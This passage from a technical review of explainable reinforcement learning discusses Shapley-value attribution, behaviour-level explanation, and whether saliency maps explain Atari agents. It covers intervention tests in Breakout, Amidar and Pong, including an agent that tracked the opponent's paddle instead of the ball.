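|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Actual return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |

In the first row, whichever feature becomes known first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. The sign affects which way the vehicle turns but not how well it does, because both routes are equally good. The sign also lowers the predicted return, because it reveals that the vehicle is at the far junction. The 2018 critic maps concern this third quantity, the predicted return, so a bright patch on one of them does not establish that that area of the screen affected the agent's actions or score.

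These results depend on how the method treats unknown features. Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the situations the agent visits that match the known features. Unlike blurring, this avoids impossible inputs. But it also gives the distance half the credit for the right turn even if the vehicle's program uses only the direction, because on this route the direction can be inferred from the distance. The alternative is to fill in unknown features independently of the known ones. A feature the program never uses then gets zero credit, but the policy has to respond to combinations that never occur, such as a sign pointing right at 2 miles.

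Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. The values are statistical contributions, and a causal explanation based on them is a hypothesis that needs to be tested separately. Shapley values are mathematically guaranteed to divide credit according to stated rules of fairness, but they can still credit a feature that the network ignores.

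The other obstacle is the amount of computation. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each requires an average over the agent's situations. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4×4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as near the limit for exact calculation. An 80×80 Atari frame is far beyond that limit if each of its 6,400 pixels is treated as a feature.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the exact calculation of Shapley values with two trained networks. One estimates what the agent would do with some features hidden, and the other outputs the Shapley values directly. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. An error of 0.01 would correspond to a typical error of about 0.1 in each value, which is not negligible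 beside a contribution of 0.25. Training also converged in a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, after about as many updates as in versions with fewer features. The accuracy there is unknown because the exact values cannot be computed at that size. Beechey and Şimşek had not yet tested whether the explanations help users.

### Whole policies, key moments and recurring behaviour

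Methods for explaining single actions are only part of XRL. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled the papers covered by three surveys and counted 192 on whole policies, 105 on single actions, 17 on the learning process, 11 on trajectories and 3 on an agent's objectives.

One way to explain an opaque agent's policy is to train an interpretable copy of it. Saulières lists 34 works that do this. Half use decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, and nine use graphs. Some of these graphs are finite-state machines, which reduce a recurrent agent's memory to a limited set of states with rules for moving between them. A reader could then follow how past frames affect the present choice, which a saliency map of one frame doesn't show. However, the copy may behave differently from the original agent, so explanations drawn from it may be wrong.

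Other methods pick out key moments. HIGHLIGHTS summarizes an agent's play using situations where the Q-values of the available actions differ most, so the choice of action matters. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes StateMask, which trains a second network to substitute random actions wherever this barely reduces the reward, and treats the remaining steps as critical. Researchers can check whether the steps a method picks out are critical by disrupting them and measuring how far the agent's reward falls, though this doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did.

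A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the decision, such as how far the ball in Breakout would have to move for the agent to go left instead of right. This suits the way people often ask for reasons, which is to ask why one thing happened rather than another. Saulières notes that XRL has relatively few such methods.

Rachum and colleagues argue that explainable reinforcement learning also needs to explain patterns of behaviour, which fall between single actions and whole policies. They give the example of a music service that plays the same song for 10% of requests, where each choice could be reasonable on its own and only the pattern needs explaining. Their proposal, Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning (BXRL), defines a behaviour as a function *m* that assigns a policy a higher number the more strongly it shows the behaviour. For tailgating,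 *m* could be the average probability of not slowing down across a fixed set of situations where another car is close ahead. A researcher can then look for what makes *m* high, for instance by dividing it among features with Shapley values or by finding which training experiences raised it.

The 2018 claims about aiming and tunnelling concern patterns of this kind, but each saliency map covers only one moment. Defining a measure first would at least clarify what the maps are meant to explain. So far, BXRL is only a way of posing the problem. Rachum and colleagues defined a collision measure for a simulated car from six hand-picked situations and tracked it through training, but did not implement a method for explaining it. Choosing the situations is also difficult. A measure of overtaking based on cars 20 metres ahead would give a low score to an agent that overtakes often but waits until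 the gap is 10 metres.

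## Whether a saliency map explains what an agent does

The claim that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels is causal. It means the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and steers the ball towards them as a result. A saliency map measures only how much the agent's outputs change when part of one image is altered. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* examines the inference from the map to the claim and proposes testing the claim by editing the game.

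### From a heatmap to a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that were based on saliency maps. All 46 relied on the assumption that high saliency indicates what the agent is focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims were tested further. Annasamy and Sycara tested two of them by changing the game. For example, they added a pellet beside a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual path, and the agent passed it by, as it would if it had memorised the route. The third claim concerned Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface for air. The researchers watched more games and found that the agent mostly died of suffocation, as their saliency maps had suggested.

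Other claims were too vague to test. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone might falsify a "misunderstanding". A researcher could redraw the diver to look less like an enemy and count the shots, but the claim as worded does not predict any particular result. They therefore recommend a fixed form:

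{concepts} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

For Breakout, this becomes: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, resulting in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Their argument against relying on the map alone then runs as follows:

1. An explanation of this form credits the agent with a representation of something a person would name, such as a tunnel.
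2. The representation no longer changes once training is over, so its relationship to saliency should hold wherever the concept appears.
3. If a researcher changes the game but keeps the concept, the saliency on it should therefore stay much the same.
4. In their tests, it often did not, or it stayed the same while the agent's behaviour changed.

The kind of change matters. A game keeps an internal state, such as the position of the ball, and draws the screen from it. The network then turns the screen into logits. A blur alters the screen after the game has drawn it, so the result may match no possible state of the game. Atrey and colleagues edited the state instead, using ToyBox, a re-implementation of Atari games that gives access to the game's variables, and let the game draw the new screen. They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

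| Intervention | Changes the game state? | Changes the concept of interest? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | No | Adding noise to the pixels |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | No | Mirroring the screen |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes, unintentionally | Teleporting the player |

Most saliency methods distort the input, but the argument requires semantics-preserving changes. Whether a change preserves the semantics depends on the concept used in the claim. For example, moving a Breakout tunnel preserves the concept "a tunnel" but not "a tunnel that the ball is heading for".

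### Moving a tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues trained agents with A2C, an algorithm similar to A3C, on Breakout and on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. They made Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency maps, and averaged the saliency in a box around each object.

In Breakout, they shifted the wall of bricks and its tunnel sideways. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the agent might have depended more on a tunnel close to the paddle. To check this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not reappear. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location and that the presence of a tunnel did not account for it.

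The result is presented in plots and example frames, without a statistical test. The experiment also measured only saliency, while the claim about aiming concerns where the agent sends the ball. Counting hits on the moved tunnel would have tested that claim directly. The experiment undermines the saliency map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't show whether this agent did.

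### Changing the score in Amidar

The displayed score in Amidar was often as salient as the player's own figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, since the game is deterministic and a given score tends to occur at a given point on the path. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed number in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 time steps, averaging over 50 samples. Reward fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, while saliency on the score stayed close to its original course. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency:

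| Displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 (p < .001) | −0.10 (p = .002) |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 (p < .001) | −0.02 (p = .49) |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 (p = .20) | −0.02 (p = .44) |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 (p < .001) | −0.09 (p = .007) |

The paper's text describes the object saliency correlations as insignificant for all but one intervention, but by the p-values in its table, three of the four are significant, and two of the four are significant for perturbation saliency. The correlations are weak. The largest, 0.274, would account for about 7.5% of the variance, and each perturbation correlation would account for 1% at most. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because successive moments of a game are not independent. The researchers also set saliency to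 zero after the agent died, which could create some correlation by itself.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied quite different results. They are right, but the experiment also provides some evidence for the maps. High saliency on the score suggested that the agent depended on it, and the agent did play worse when the score was wrong. An agent that relies on a false score as much as a true one should produce similar maps and play worse. The maps could not show how the agent used the score.

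### Moving enemies in Amidar

Watching the maps, the researchers had the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This would fit an agent that had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. They checked the impression over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, and then by moving enemies closer and further away. These are the correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency, with an asterisk where p < .05:

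| Enemy | Object, ordinary play | Object, enemy moved | Perturbation, ordinary play | Perturbation, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.126* |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191* | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119* | −0.022 | −0.283* | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.028 | −0.320* | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217* | 0.032 |

The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.03, because the paper reports a p-value of .35, which fits −0.03 over 1,000 frames.

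In ordinary play, the impression that enemies are more salient when they are closer was mostly wrong for object saliency but right for perturbation saliency, where it held for all five enemies. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* reports no correlation for either method, but its appendix contradicts this. The appendix also makes a stronger case for testing saliency maps by intervention than the text does, because the pattern in perturbation saliency largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. A weak effect remained for enemy 1, which had the largest sample, and the smaller samples for the other enemies could have hidden effects of similar size.

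### How far the argument reaches

The first premise holds only if the claim is about a general concept. An agent may rely on a tunnel at the left edge, where its tunnels usually form, without having a concept of tunnels that applies elsewhere. The original map would then be accurate for the frame it came from, and only the general description of the strategy would be wrong. Atrey and colleagues accept that an agent may divide the game into different concepts than a person would, and regard exposing such mismatches as part of the method's purpose.

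The second premise is weaker than it looks. An agent that recognises tunnels everywhere could still reasonably depend on them to different degrees, for example because a tunnel matters more when the ball is about to enter it. Saliency should be expected to stay constant only if everything that affects the tunnel's usefulness does too. The Amidar score test has the opposite problem, because saliency did stay constant and the researchers still counted this against the explanation.

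Like blurred frames, edited games can be unfamiliar to the agent. For example, an Amidar score that starts at 3,000 and counts down never occurs in normal play. Some of the lost reward could therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than from losing information that guided the agent's actions.

The tests cover two games and use feed-forward agents, which lack the LSTM memory of the 2018 agents. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary and say they emphasize methods of explanation, not the explanations. They also warn that repeated interventions would work poorly on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier interventions. Their results therefore do not refute what Greydanus and colleagues said about particular agents, but they do show that the same kind of inference can fail. This shifts the burden of proof to anyone who makes such an inference without testing it.

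### A Pong agent that relied on its opponent

Later work found a clear case of a misleading interpretation in Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so an agent can use the paddle to estimate the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the paddle and the ball. Importance maps of agents trained on the pixels highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that tracks the ball and aims past its opponent.

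The researchers then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Their PPO agents had averaged 16.4 in the original game, where scores run from −21 to 21 and random play gets −20.7. With the opponent hidden, the agents did no better than random play.

What led the researchers to try this was a different type of agent, which they call a Successive Concept Bottleneck agent, or SCoBot. It makes every decision through quantities that a person can read:

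1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size.
2. Fixed functions compute relations between them, such as distance and speed.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and an algorithm then converts it into a decision tree.

In Pong, the tree chose a move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle was the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen. They fixed this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents scored 17.5 in the original game, up from 17.2, and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

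The tree explains only the SCoBot. The evidence that the pixel agents used the same shortcut comes from the hidden-opponent test, but a missing paddle also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could itself lower their scores. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reduces this concern with a test in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, so its position no longer follows the ball as it travels to the agent. PPO agents' scores fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Agents trained on this version reached 18.1, so it is not inherently hard, and human players did about as well on it (−12.2) as on the original (−13.7).

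The saliency maps correctly showed that the agents depended on the opponent's paddle, but the assumed reason was mistaken. A highlighted paddle looks the same whether the agent is trying to shoot past it or using it to locate the ball.

SCoBots avoid this ambiguity, but Delfosse and colleagues relied on software that reads the objects almost perfectly from the console's memory, and the relations between objects do not yet describe structures such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

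### Agents that fail at easier games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended such tests to many games, using changes meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty alone. About 130 people practised one of 15 games and then played both the original and a changed version. Average human scores rose in 13 of the games. Most agents did much worse on the changed versions:

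| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm designed for training across many machines, handled the changes to Pong and Freeway, so agents do not always learn the Pong shortcut. But it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, while SCoBots lost less than 30% in nine.

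Blüml and colleagues attribute these failures to shortcuts, but for many of the games the scores don't establish this. An agent that has only seen moving cars may fail when the cars are stationary because the scene is new, whatever cues it used before. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys has little to do once they are gone, so its score of zero reflects the goal it learned rather than a misreading of the screen. The Pong result is more informative because the change breaks one specific link, between the paddle and the ball.

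The paper also argues that only altering the environment can expose a shortcut explicitly. This is too strong, since the SCoBot's decision tree pointed to the Pong shortcut before anyone hid the paddle. But the results do weaken the common assumption that if an agent plays well and its saliency map highlights sensible objects, it must be using those objects as a person would.

### Adding up saliency by object

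Beylier and colleagues used saliency to predict the result of an intervention. They labelled the pixels of 50 frames by object and averaged each object's share of the saliency over the frames, which gave a short profile of each agent. In Breakout, the bricks' share was about three times as large for agents trained with DQN or the related QR-DQN as for those trained with A2C or PPO. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, only the DQN and QR-DQN agents' scores collapsed. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, and found no measurable effect on any of the agents.

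This is evidence for saliency because the prediction could have failed. Every profile came from the same frames, so if the bricks' saliency had come from their size or contrast, it should have been similar for all the agents. The difference had to come from the networks, and it matched a difference in how the agents played. The claim was also more modest than the one about tunnels. It was only that some agents depended heavily on how the bricks looked, and it did not cover what the agents were trying to do.

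The comparison alone is weak evidence, because DQN and QR-DQN differ from A2C and PPO in many ways, any of which might cause both the brick saliency and the fragility. Beylier and colleagues tested one of these differences, the replay buffer, which stores past experience for DQN and QR-DQN to reuse in training. Enlarging it raised the bricks' share of saliency from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers had less saliency on the bricks and also withstood the recolouring better, which links brick saliency to fragility within a single algorithm. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

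A similar test used a version of Pong with two balls. In 100 trials, an agent could reach either ball but not both, and agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference.

The Breakout result does not hold for every DQN agent. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their DQN agent scored 144, compared with 123 before, a difference well within the uncertainty of the two figures. The score of i-DQN, another agent that learns Q-values, fell from 259 to 103. The two studies used different colours and lengths of training, and Blüml and colleagues made no saliency maps of these agents, so nobody knows whether their DQN agent had low saliency on the bricks or would count against the link.

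Beylier and colleagues also found that DQN and QR-DQN focused on the bricks when they repeated the analysis with the 2018 blur, measuring changes in the last hidden layer instead of the logits. But in their Pong games, more than 60% of the saliency from the blur fell on the background, outside any labelled object, so a profile that counts only the objects omits most of the saliency.

The main practical limit is the need for labels. For Atari, the researchers took the positions of moving objects from the console's memory and used only frames in which every object was present and none overlapped. Most images from outside a game have no such labels, and whoever adds them decides in advance what an agent can appear to depend on. Beylier and colleagues note that relations such as distance and velocity are especially hard to label. The Pong shortcut was such a relation, because the SCoBot's decision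 tree used the distance between the paddles. A profile could show how much of the saliency falls on the opponent's paddle, but it has no entry for that distance.
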